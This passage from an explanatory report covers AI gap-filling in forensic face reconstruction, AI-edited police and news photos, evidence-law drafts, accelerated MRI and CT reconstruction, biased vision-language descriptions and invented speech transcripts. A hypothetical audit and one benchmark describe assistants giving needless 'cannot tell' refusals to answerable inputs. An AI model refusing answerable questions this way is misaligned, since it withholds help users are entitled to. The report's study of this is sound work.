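Newer image models may make better guesses, but Cooper and Farid suspect that the limit comes from the problem rather than the model's power, and the calculation above supports their view.

### When a witness supplies the missing information

A system can do better when it receives more evidence. *IdentiFace* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a tiny surveillance picture and adds a rough sketch and a written description from a witness. A diffusion model turns these into a realistic face, and face recognition software finds the most similar real face in a database. The witness looks at both faces and accepts the result, marks a region to redraw, or undoes the last change, much as a witness helps a police artist revise a drawing.

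In simulations with the best version, the closest face in the database belonged to the right person 84% of the time on one collection of portraits and 85% on another. Most of this success depended on the sketch. A model given only the written description found the right person less than 1% of the time, and a restoration program given only the 8 × 8 picture did so about 1% of the time. With both a sketch and a description, the success rates were 53% and 44% in a single attempt.

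These sketches were much better evidence than a witness could normally give, because Liu and colleagues generated them from the true photographs. An AI model wrote the descriptions from the same photographs. The simulated witness could also measure how similar each new version was to the true face, and used that measurement to decide which changes to undo.

The generated faces were not especially close to the real ones either. Their average similarity was about 0.33, below the 0.38 that Liu and colleagues treat as the minimum for two pictures of the same person. The search succeeded because nobody else in the database was closer, and a larger database would contain more people who might be.

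The researchers also tried the system with eight volunteers, who recreated the faces of six people from noisy 24 × 24 pictures. In 20 of 24 attempts, at least one of two recognition programs ranked the right person first among 18,204 faces within 20 minutes. But the volunteers could see a photograph of the person throughout, so the test didn't depend on memory. The database also always included the right person. In a real investigation the culprit may be missing from it, and the system would still show the closest face it found.

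All four failures involved the same two people, and for each person the search kept returning the same wrong face. An investigator could easily mistake that consistency for confirmation. A witness who sees the same stranger's face after every round might start to remember it as the culprit's.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that biased training data could make the system work worse for some ethnic groups. Their results are a reason to study the system as a source of leads for investigators to check. A fair test would need witnesses who work from memory, some culprits who aren't in the database, and a police artist for comparison.

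### Altered pictures from police and reporters

Police have also published invented details when they weren't trying to identify anyone. In September 2026 police in Auckland, New Zealand, posted a photograph of a recovered bass guitar, which they described as a Fender worth $4,299. Commenters noticed the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand, and did not believe the price. The guitar was a Fender, but a staff member had used AI to sharpen a blurry picture and the tool had added the wrong logo, according to News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), an AI-written article based on reporting by the broadcaster RNZ. Police called the photograph "genuine" but said using AI on it broke their rules.

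If the blur left both brands possible, the tool filled the gap with a plausible guess, as upsamplers did with the licence plate digit. Commenters caught the error because the logo conflicted with the caption, but they would have had no reason to question a wrong digit on a licence plate.

In 2025, an officer in Westbrook, Maine, told ChatGPT only to add a police badge to a photograph of seized drugs, but the chatbot also changed the evidence in the picture. Nobody in the department knew it could do that, according to The Star's *US police say they mistakenly posted AI-generated drug seizure photo on Facebook* (2025). The police chief then decided to stop posting evidence pictures, Bangor Daily News (2025) reported. A year later, police in Vancouver deleted and replaced a picture of seized drugs and cash that was labelled "made with AI" (Steacy, *Vancouver police explain ‘made with AI’ image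 of seized drugs, cash*, 2026).

In November 2026, Olivia Reingold of The Free Press posted a picture from the election-night event of Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's new senator-elect, to show that people there were wearing luxury brands. Vanity Fair noticed that one woman's shoes and bag had details that the real designs lack. Reingold replied that she had used ChatGPT to "brighten and sharpen" the picture, but that the woman really was wearing Valentino shoes and carrying a Chanel bag. "The observation holds," she wrote, in a post quoted by The A.V. Club's *Free Press journalist unashamedly admits she "sharpened" anti-El-Sayed photo with ChatGPT*.

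She may well be right, since she was there. But without the original photograph, readers can only take her word for it, because ChatGPT may have drawn the details in the enhanced picture that identify the brands.

### What courts require

In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), a murder case in King County, Washington, the judge excluded a phone video that had been enhanced for the defence with commercial AI software. The judge found that forensic video analysts did not generally accept the method and that the enhanced version could confuse the jury. Other courts don't have to follow the decision, because it came from a trial court.

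In federal courts, Rule 702 requires expert testimony, including testimony that relies on AI, to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. It is less clear what happens when the witness is an officer who typed a prompt and does not know how the software works. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

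A proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by holding AI output that a party presents without an expert to the standards for expert testimony. The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules published a version for comment in August 2025. Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee decided not to move the rule forward and rewrote it (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

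Under the new draft, a party would normally have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional cases, other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough. A note to judges suggests asking whether the training data represent "the population involved in the case at hand", whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether others can reproduce the output.

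The question about training data addresses the prior directly, but a good answer wouldn't make a completed face reliable. In the earlier example with 80% dogs, a sampler with exactly the right prior still got 74% of cats wrong. The question about validation is a stronger test, because a party offering an unmasked face would have to explain why a method that misses about half of senators at a strict threshold should work on the defendant.

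None of this is in force. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

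A second draft, Rule 901(c), covers deepfakes. A party who claims that AI fabricated an item "in whole or in part" would first have to present evidence of the fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely authentic than not. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules is keeping this draft in reserve because courts have seen few such cases and only fifteen judges in a survey reported dealing with the issue.

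Neither draft rule fits well when a photograph has been sharpened with AI without disclosure. Rule 707 is meant for acknowledged AI output that amounts to an expert's opinion, but a witness could present the picture as an ordinary photograph. Rule 901(c) could cover a logo or face that AI invented, but the other side would need evidence that AI had changed something, which is hard to get without the original.

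Police rules help only partly. New Zealand's policy is for staff to label AI output and name the tool unless they have a clear operational reason not to, according to News Wire. A label would have warned people about the guitar picture, but not that the logo was wrong. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence, an American advisory body, has stricter guidance for forensic examiners. They should preserve the original, work on a copy and document their steps so that another examiner can repeat them. Examiners can't easily meet the last requirement with a chatbot that draws a different face on every run.

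### What to check before using an enhanced picture

Anyone relying on an enhanced picture should first get the original file. Some cameras now save the original or store data in the enhanced file that can be used to recover it. They should also find out which tool processed the picture, what instructions the user gave, and whether the user supplied other photographs. If those included pictures of a suspect, a resemblance to the suspect is not evidence of who was in the original photograph.

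The next step is to check the disputed detail in the original photograph. If the headstock is too blurred to show a brand, the enhanced version can't establish which brand it was. Witnesses should describe what they remember before they see any completed face, since a sharp but invented one could influence their memory.

Running the tool again can expose some guesses, and so can shrinking or blurring the result to compare it with the original. But a wrong detail can pass both tests, as PULSE's white faces did.

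When someone has used a completed face to search a database, two error rates matter: how often the method misses the right person, and how often it picks out a stranger from a database of that size. Both should come from tests on pictures of similar quality, with separate results for each demographic group. Cooper and Farid report how often the method misses the right person when tested on senators, but not how often it picks out a stranger, and they give neither rate by race.

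Any match then needs support from evidence the model did not help produce. The Auckland police traced the stolen bass through such evidence, an online listing with a matching serial number, so the false logo embarrassed them but did not affect the investigation.

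## Medical scans reconstructed from partial data

Doctors also rely on images completed from partial data, and the missing data is often left out on purpose. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner builds an image from many measurements, each recording how strongly one pattern of coarse or fine stripes is present. Skipping some of them shortens the scan, so the patient has less time to move and the hospital can scan more people. At fourfold acceleration, the scanner skips three quarters of the measurements, and many slightly different images of the brain would fit the rest.

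Lowering the dose of an X-ray makes every measurement less reliable. X-rays arrive as separate photons, and a detector's count varies at random by roughly its square root. A lower dose means fewer photons, so the variation is a larger share of the count. It is about 0.3% with 100,000 photons and 1.8% with 3,000, and a variation of 1.8% can be enough to hide a faint shadow.

Software then supplies what the scanner didn't measure. *US regulatory considerations for low field magnetic resonance imaging systems* explains that a neural network learns from pairs of images, one low quality and one high quality, and applies what it learned to new patients. Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations in medical devices*, point out that the network may make up for lost information with patterns that aren't specific to the patient. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which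 has cleared more than 80 devices that reconstruct images with AI.

The prior in these systems includes how common a disease was among past patients. Suppose a type of faint spot was a real lesion in one of every 100 past scans, so the prior odds are 99 to 1 against a lesion. If the partial data favour a lesion by 20 to 1, the odds are still about 5 to 1 against, and the most probable completion shows healthy tissue. A full scan that favoured a lesion by 2,000 to 1 would make a lesion more probable than not. Leaving the spot out is correct for about five in six patients with such partial data, but it hides a real lesion from the doctor in the rest.

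### How lesions disappear and appear

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) gave an early demonstration in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*. They studied a related task, in which a network receives a complete brain MRI image of one type and converts it to another. They trained three types of network, varying the share of tumour images in the target set across 11 levels from 0% to 100%, and used a classifier to look for tumours in the results.

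One of the three, CycleGAN, is trained on unmatched collections of the two image types to produce images that resemble the target collection. The classifier detected tumours in its output more often when the target collection contained more of them. CycleGAN removed tumours when all the target images were healthy, and added them to healthy brains when all the targets showed tumours. A network trained to minimise pixel error on matched pairs did much better, failing badly only when its training data contained no tumours. The classifier was only 80% accurate, and the researchers call their main example a caricature. Devices trained on matched pairs should be less prone to this fault, though Granstedt and colleagues warn that even a large collection may contain no examples of a rare abnormality.

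More ordinary systems can also lose small details. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026), researchers added blood vessels to one brain image, removed some from another, and simulated a fast MRI scan of each. The network treated the faint trace of each change as noise and returned almost the same image as it had before the change. If a patient had the extra vessels, the reconstruction would therefore omit them.

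*Does FLAIR super-resolution erase or hallucinate small white-matter lesions?* (Khodakarami, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a count of such losses. The researchers studied small bright spots in the brain's white matter, which predict stroke and dementia. An expert had marked 2,597 of them on detailed scans of 29 people. The researchers blurred the scans to imitate the thicker slices that hospitals usually take, sharpened them again with three methods, and ran a program that finds the spots.

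Losing real spots was a much bigger problem than adding false ones. When ECLARE, the best method, sharpened scans with 3 mm slices, the program missed 24% of the spots it had found on the detailed scans. With 5 mm slices, it missed 38%. Sharpening was still better than leaving the thick slices alone. The true losses may be larger, because the program found only 44% of spots under 3 mm across even on the detailed scans, and these percentages leave out any spots it missed there.

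Another method used a second, sharp scan of the same person as a guide. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction (2025)* suggests that combining different types of scan can reduce invented features. Here the guide did not measurably help, probably because these spots often look like their surroundings on that type of scan. The program overestimated the spots' total volume by 54% on scans reconstructed with this method at 5 mm, compared with 15% on the detailed scans.

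Software that fills in missing scan data can invent structures. Granstedt and colleagues show a CT scan (a three-dimensional X-ray) to which an upsampler added two loops of bowel that the patient didn't have. Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues, in *Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI*, report a clinical case in which the software inserted a false sign of cartilage coming loose in a joint. These examples don't show how often such errors happen.

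Granstedt and colleagues reserve the word "hallucination" for errors that look plausible. Radiologists recognise the streaks that older methods leave and can allow for them, but an extra loop of bowel looks like real anatomy. A system that makes fewer errors could therefore do more harm if doctors are less likely to notice them.

### What a pixel score can and cannot show

Developers usually judge a reconstruction by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a score in decibels (dB) based on the average squared error of all the pixels. Higher is better, and a fall of 10 dB means ten times as much squared error. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, work out how much erasing a lesion changes the score:

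change in PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 + f(r − 1))

Here f is the lesion's share of the brain's volume, and r is how many times larger the squared error is inside the lesion than elsewhere. A small stroke of 100 mm³, nearly 6 mm across, takes up about 0.007% of a 1.4-litre brain. Even with r = 100, erasing it lowers the PSNR by only 0.03 dB. The value of r is an assumption, but at any realistic value, erasing a lesion this small would be hard to detect in the average error.

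The score can also fall sharply when an image has lost little of diagnostic value. Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* by running diagnostic programs on reconstructed images. They used brain MRI scans from 501 people with gliomas, a type of tumour, and a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. They simulated faster scans and lower doses, then reconstructed the images with a U-Net (a standard network), a GAN and a diffusion model.

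One program outlined the tumour in the MRI scans. Its Dice score, which measures how well its outline overlaps the correct one, was 0.72 on the original scans, where a perfect match would be 1.

| Method | PSNR at 4× speed | PSNR at 16× speed | Dice at 4× speed | Dice at 16× speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 42.9 dB | 31.8 dB | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| GAN | 37.7 dB | 32.3 dB | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Diffusion | 40.2 dB | 34.6 dB | 0.72 | 0.71 |

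Wohlrapp and colleagues describe this as a fall of over 10 dB in image quality and a change of no more than about 3% in the Dice score. Only the U-Net's image quality fell that much, and its Dice score fell by about 7%; 3% is roughly the average for the three methods. Even for the U-Net, the contrast is striking, since its squared error rose about thirteenfold.

On chest X-rays, the average accuracy for 12 findings changed by about 1%. Accuracy fell more for the harder findings. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, accuracy for lung lesions fell from 0.80 on the originals to 0.77 with the U-Net at the lowest dose. Accuracy for consolidation, a filling of the air spaces, stayed at 0.91.

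These results are reassuring about large or obvious abnormalities. They are weaker evidence about the small stroke in the calculation, because brain tumours are usually large and easy to see. Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies of brain MRI and found none that used a public dataset selected for acute stroke or bleeding, so a method can top the field's rankings without anyone having tested it on the lesions it is most likely to erase.

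### Whether reconstruction adds bias

Because averages can hide differences between groups, Wohlrapp and colleagues also compared the diagnostic programs' errors by sex, age and race before and after reconstruction. They measured bias as the largest gap between groups in how often the program flagged people with a finding or wrongly flagged people without it. For the chest X-rays, 12 findings and three methods gave 36 comparisons for each attribute.

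| Attribute | Significantly more bias | Significantly less bias | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 8 | 0 | 28 |
| Age | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| Race | 0 | 0 | 36 |

Chance alone would produce about two significant results in 36 tests, so eight in the same direction suggest a real effect of sex. But the comparisons aren't independent, because all three methods used the same patients and the same diagnostic program.

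The zeros for race are much weaker evidence of safety than they appear. Only 176 of the 56,810 patients in the collection are American Indian or Alaska Native, and the researchers tested on a fifth of the data, so the error bars were very wide. When the researchers merged the two smallest groups into "Other", some of the changes by race became significant.

Across all tasks, including MRI, the median increase in bias by sex was 24%. The average gap by sex on the original images was only about 5 percentage points, so a typical increase would be around one point. A few changes were closer to 5 points, enough to matter across a large population. The average gap by age was 17 points before any reconstruction. Most of the bias in the final diagnosis therefore came from the diagnostic programs. The MRI scans showed no significant changes, but that test set had only about 100 people.

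Wohlrapp and colleagues then retrained the reconstruction networks in two ways, leaving the diagnostic programs unchanged. Showing the networks every combination of sex, age and race equally often cut the median increase in sex bias from 24.1% to 10.6%. Adding a penalty for unequal diagnostic errors cut it to 7.6%. For a gap of 5 points, either reduction amounts to less than one point. The penalty also lowered the PSNR of the MRI scans by about 7%, and neither method had a consistent effect on diagnosing tumours. The researchers recommend correcting the diagnostic program first, but that may also be difficult. *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis* cites a benchmark of ten correction methods on nine medical datasets, in which none was significantly better than using no correction.

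Studies that compare only image quality can give a different impression. Du, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Fairness Biases in Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, trained a U-Net on brain scans and found better scores for women than for men, and for younger people than for older ones. Average peak signal-to-noise ratio was 8.7 dB for adults under 40 and 6.7 dB for those over 65. Training on equal numbers from each group left the gap almost unchanged.

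So unequal training data can't be the main cause. Du and colleagues suspect that anatomy is, since women tend to have smaller heads and older people have less brain tissue for the size of their skull. A smaller head also leaves more empty background in the image. Background is easy to reconstruct, so it could raise a woman's score even if her brain were reconstructed no better. Du and colleagues doubt that the smallest differences matter clinically, but they warn that these could cause errors in later analysis. Wohlrapp and colleagues mention a 2024 study that also found quality gaps in ultrasound tomography. Such gaps are a reason to check diagnoses by group, but a gap in PSNR doesn't show that anyone received a worse diagnosis.

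### What radiologists see in the results

Diagnostic programs are a convenient substitute for radiologists, who may react differently to the same picture. Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies and found only 18 that recorded both a pixel score and a radiologist's assessment of the same data. They took these counts mainly from abstracts, so the real number may be higher.

One study compared a two-minute brain scan with the usual ten-minute one in 66 examinations. Two radiologists agreed on the main diagnosis in 65 of them and rated the overall quality of the two scans about the same. In the remaining case, a tiny spot that might have been a recent stroke was harder to see on the fast scan. The fast scan also used thicker slices, so the reconstruction software may not have caused the difference.

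*Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI* found no significant loss in the detection of serious cancers when scans ran at six times the normal speed, though detection trended downward (p = 0.08). At three times the normal speed, the study's eight readers thought the reconstructed images looked better than the full scans, although the scanner had collected only a third of the data.

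The benefit can also depend on who reads the scan. In *Deep-learning reconstruction for noncontrast head computed tomography*, trainee radiologists detected strokes more accurately with AI reconstruction than with an older method (scoring 0.888 against 0.844), but specialists did worse with it (0.857 against 0.911). The specialists may have relied on subtle signs that the new method smoothed away, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm that.

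*Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* compared two kinds of AI reconstruction. All three readers reported fewer false tumours with the sharper one, and their ability to find real tumours didn't change significantly. In *Accelerating Stroke MRI With Diffusion Probabilistic Models Through Large‐Scale Pre‐Training*, a radiologist compared scans from 80 patients and rated those taken at twice the normal speed about the same as standard ones for image quality and visible anatomy. These ratings don't show whether any strokes were missed.

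### What regulators ask and what a hospital can test

In the United States, a manufacturer can get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, as *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* explains. High-risk devices need direct evidence of safety and effectiveness. Equivalence to an older product doesn't show how often a reconstruction erases small lesions from the scans of a particular hospital's patients.

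More specific advice is still unfinished. FDA issued *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* as a draft in January 2025, according to Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*. Its main expectations are that developers test performance on representative populations, deal with bias early and monitor the product after release, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. It was still a draft in May 2026, according to Chen (2026), in *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*, and FDA has the final version on a lower-priority list. FDA did finish *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which covers software changes that a manufacturer plans in advance.

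Mai and colleagues summarise related rules. British, Canadian and American regulators jointly ask for data that represent the intended patients and for tests independent of the training data. European law requires clinical evidence suited to a device's purpose, and it requires high-risk AI to be accurate and robust. Mai and colleagues conclude that an average pixel score can't support a claim about detecting small lesions.

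A hospital can test that claim on its own scanners. The cleanest method is to take full scans, discard some of the raw measurements and reconstruct images from the rest, so that the full and reconstructed images come from the same moment. Many commercial scanners don't export raw data, in which case the hospital can ask volunteers to have a fast scan and a standard scan in one visit. Radiologists should read the two sets separately, without knowing which is which, and the hospital should count missed and invented lesions by size. The test needs to include the small strokes, bleeds or tumours that the hospital's doctors look for. Any diagnostic software the hospital uses should also be run on both sets.

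Differences between groups are harder to detect. If doctors found 90% of lesions in women and 85% in men, a hospital would need nearly 700 confirmed cases of each sex for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Comparing two scans of the same person takes fewer patients, but most hospitals would still have to pool their results, especially for small racial groups.

Once the system is in use, radiologists also need a way to check doubtful findings. They can look for a suspicious spot in a conventional reconstruction of the same data, though a faint lesion may be invisible in both. If the finding would change the treatment, the safest check is a full scan of that area. The hospital should repeat its tests after a software update or a scanner change, because either can alter what the network fills in.

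## Assistants that describe unclear images or transcribe unclear speech

Gaps in an input are even harder to notice when an AI system fills them with words than when it fills them in a picture. A photograph of someone arranging flowers, taken from behind, may not show whether the person is a man or a woman. If the system writes "He is arranging flowers", it presents the person as a man, and the reader sees no blur to suggest that this detail was unclear.

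Vision-language models produce text from a picture and a question, and speech recognisers produce a transcript from a recording. The output of both depends partly on the input and partly on patterns in the training data, so they can fill gaps in the input or override it, as image generators do.

### Stating what a picture doesn't show

*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four small open models on pictures of workers with hidden faces. Gemini generated 60 pictures for each of 15 jobs, and a human checker discarded any with visible signs of gender. Each model had to describe what the person was doing and, separately, guess in one word whether the person was male or female.

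In the free descriptions, three of the models almost always used neutral wording such as "the person", while the fourth, LLaVA, mentioned gender more often. When forced to guess, all four usually answered "male", even for most of the jobs done mainly by women.

| Job | Women among US workers | LLaVA's free descriptions (woman / man) | "Male" when forced to guess, four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 5% | 0% / 7% | 100% |
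| Florist | 66% | 2% / 43% | 82–88% |
| Nurse | 87% | 2% / 7% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 27% / 8% | 88–97% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 8% / 0% | 12–40% |

Most American hairdressers are women, so the models weren't simply repeating job statistics. LLaVA's answers also depended on the form of the request. It described more hairdressers as women than as men, but when it had to choose a gender, it called 97% of the same pictures male. An auditor who tried only one of these requests would have been wrong about the direction of the bias in the other.

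The pictures may have been less neutral than they looked. Changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the association with women in one model's internal activity, and a human checker could easily overlook such a cue. Marin-Llobet and colleagues got similar results with real photographs, but only for nurses and construction workers. They describe the forced guess as a probe, not a realistic use. The free descriptions are closer to what users see and much more reassuring. Software that requires an entry under "sex" would push a model to guess in the same way.

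*How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025) had models pick a person's occupation from a list after seeing only their face, and the choices skewed by race and gender. One small model cited the person's smile as its reason for choosing "engineer" for a man and "homemaker" for a woman. *Bias in the Picture* (2025) used 1,343 questions about news photographs and found that answers involving occupation and gender were especially prone to stereotypes. Models that kept more closely to what the photograph showed were not necessarily less biased.

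Most photographs don't show family relationships or nationality. A woman and a girl at a table could be mother and daughter, aunt and niece, or teacher and pupil, so captioning them as mother and daughter means choosing one of several possibilities.

### Answering from memory when the picture disagrees

A model can also override a plainly visible detail. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, such as by adding a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They then asked five leading models to count the legs, stripes or other altered features. The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, they were right 17% of the time, and 76% of their answers gave the count for the usual version. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2%.

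The 17% is an average over seven kinds of picture, including optical illusions with yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%. Without the illusions, the average is about 11%. A simple classifier that read the output of the models' vision components detected the extra legs about 95% of the time, so missing visual information can't explain most of the errors. Removing the background raised accuracy to 38%, which suggests that recognising a familiar scene triggers the usual answer. But some of the pictures were also hard for people, who scored between about 45% and 96% under a time limit.

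*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) introduces an easier test, with 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures in which the numbers to count are mostly small. People scored 97.5% on the altered pictures, but that figure comes from majority votes of 25 people, which hide individual mistakes. The 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. In more than three quarters of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number.

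Models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones. When the picture lacked a part, they gave the usual number about two thirds of the time, compared with 22% to 36% when it had extra parts. An assistant with this weakness could describe a three-legged dog as having four legs.

The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so these scores may understate what the commercial products can do. When they switched it on for four open models, accuracy rose by only about four points. Warning all the models that some pictures had been altered also added about four points. Special training can help more, but the benefit may be narrow. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), training one small model to count legs on simple drawings raised its score on Vo and colleagues' animal pictures from 0% to 35%, but helped much less with the other subjects.

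Newer models seem to do better on the original test. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 60% on it. That score combines counting and yes-or-no questions, so it isn't directly comparable with the 17%. But the 2025 models averaged only 25% on the yes-or-no questions about altered pictures, so including those questions is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

None of these figures estimates everyday error rates, because most dogs have four legs and a model answering from memory will usually be right. For the same reason, a high score on ordinary photographs is weak evidence that a model is using the photograph.

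### Words written into silence

A speech recogniser has a similar problem when a speaker pauses. It predicts the next word from the sound and the words so far, and the sound contributes almost nothing during a pause.

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, studied OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper using recorded interviews with 437 Americans. Some had aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury that makes it harder to produce speech. They cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each. The text Whisper invented often changed between runs, so they transcribed every segment twice, in April and May 2023, and looked for transcripts that differed and were longer than what the person had said. This method misses any invented text that was the same both times.

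They confirmed invented text in 92 of 5,335 segments from people with aphasia (1.7%) and 95 of 7,805 from the others (1.2%). About 38% of the invented passages were harmful. When a speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added sentences in which someone "killed a number of people". It added "That's my daughter." to another speaker's story about a girl who calls her father to rescue a cat. Other invented passages included thanks to viewers for watching, which suggests that part of Whisper's prior comes from online video.

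Pauses and background noise took up 41% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 15% of the others. Recordings with longer pauses tended to have more invented text, and once the researchers accounted for pauses and other differences, the remaining gap between the groups could have been due to chance. However, a follow-up by the same team, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), confirmed 56 cases of Whisper inventing text, 53 of them for people with aphasia. After similar adjustments, the odds of invented text were still about 4.5 times as high for people with aphasia, so pauses may not fully explain the gap.

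Whisper seemed to improve during 2023. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 failed segments that December, it still invented text in only 12, nine of them from people with aphasia. Some of the inventions would have disappeared even without an improvement, because they varied between runs. Neither study found comparable inventions from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI or Rev AI. But Mei and colleagues' transcripts date from October 2023, so they don't show how any of these services performs now.

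Recordings without speech are a harsher test because the correct transcript is empty. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) tested Whisper on such recordings. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that a later version, large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of the recordings.

General-purpose assistants that accept audio can fail in the same way. *HalluAudio* (2026) gives an example in which models were asked what the speaker says in a recording that contained only noise. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered, "She asked if I had seen the movie." An OpenAI model supplied a sentence about tuition costs. The question misleadingly implied that there was a speaker. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026) tested ten models, including the more recent Gemini 3.7 Flash, and all of them invented least about speech and most about music.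 It asks questions about recordings instead of requesting transcripts, so it doesn't measure how often models insert words in pauses.

### A test with matched triples

Each of these tests covers part of the problem. The pictures of faceless workers are ambiguous, but the test didn't allow the answer "cannot tell". *CounterCount* pairs normal pictures with altered ones but has no ambiguous version. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) comes closer to combining these tests, but it uses scientific figures.

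An auditor can make three versions of every input. The ambiguous version leaves one detail open, the clarified version adds a cue that confirms the answer most people would expect, and the contradictory version adds a cue that rules out that answer. All three versions include "cannot tell" as an answer option.

| Input | Ambiguous | Clarified | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of a hairdresser from behind | No sign of gender | Badge reads "Ms" | Badge reads "Mr" |
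| Dictated dose of a drug, usually 50 mg | A cough covers the number | The doctor says "fifty" | The doctor says "fifteen" |
| Turkish "O beni itti" ("He or she pushed me") | No context | The sentence before is about a man | The sentence before is about a woman |
| **Correct answer** | Cannot tell | Fifty, or the expected gender | Fifteen, or the other gender |

Suppose an auditor makes 100 triples about gender, half with jobs that men usually do and half with jobs that women usually do, and tests two imaginary assistants.

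| Result per 100 inputs | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous: cannot tell / man / woman | 60 / 30 / 10 | 95 / 4 / 1 |
| Clarified: right / wrong / cannot tell | 88 / 2 / 10 | 55 / 0 / 45 |
| Contradictory: right / wrong / cannot tell | 70 / 18 / 12 | 45 / 5 / 50 |

Assistant A gave an unsupported answer to 40% of the ambiguous pictures, and B to 5%. Of A's 40 unsupported answers, 30 were "man". If both answers were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur only about twice in 1,000 tests. B's split of 4 to 1 is more lopsided, but five answers are too few to show that B favors either answer. The auditor should separate the results by type of job, because an assistant that always guesses "man" and one that follows stereotypes need different corrections.

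Needless refusals are "cannot tell" answers to the clarified and contradictory versions. A gave 22 in 200 (11%) and B gave 95 (47.5%). This measure is needed because an assistant that answered "cannot tell" to everything would score perfectly on the ambiguous pictures.

Which assistant is better depends on how much worse a false or unsupported statement is than a needless refusal. Over all 300 inputs, A made 60 such statements and 22 needless refusals, while B made 10 and 95. B therefore made 50 fewer bad statements but 73 more needless refusals, so it is the better choice if one bad statement does more harm than about one and a half needless refusals. That threshold applies when a third of real inputs are ambiguous, so an operator should reweight the results to match what its users send.

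The auditor should also collect free descriptions of the same inputs, because LLaVA's answers changed direction depending on the request. People should check every version to confirm that the cue is visible or audible and that the ambiguous version really is ambiguous.

### Abstaining, asking and showing the evidence

Many assistants rarely choose "cannot tell" when a question suggests an answer. Lan and colleagues wrote 100 such multiple-choice questions, for example about what is inside a closed box, where the correct option was "unknown". Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose that option 58% of the time, GPT-5.4 23% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 11%. The researchers kept only questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash had initially got wrong, so the rates would be higher on an ordinary selection, especially for Gemini.

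Abstaining can also make a weak model look careful. In *MISHAP-Bench*, Qwen2.5-Omni invented little on knowledge questions about speech and everyday sounds, but it declined to answer about three quarters of them.

A clarifying question avoids both errors if the user has the missing information. Someone who wants a message translated usually knows whether "o" refers to a man or a woman. But a person who uploads a stranger's photograph may know no more than the assistant, and nobody is there to answer when software processes thousands of old recordings overnight. Questions also take time, so they make the most sense when the answer would change what the user does next.

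Another option is to make the assistant cite the part of the input it relied on. With pictures, the citation can be as unreliable as the answer. In an example from *MIRAGE* (2026), three models gave three different objects as the answer to one astronomy question, and each invented details to match, such as Saturn's "prominent rings". A real detail can also be poor evidence. One model in the study of faceless workers cited a high-visibility jacket and a drill as reasons to think a construction worker was a man.

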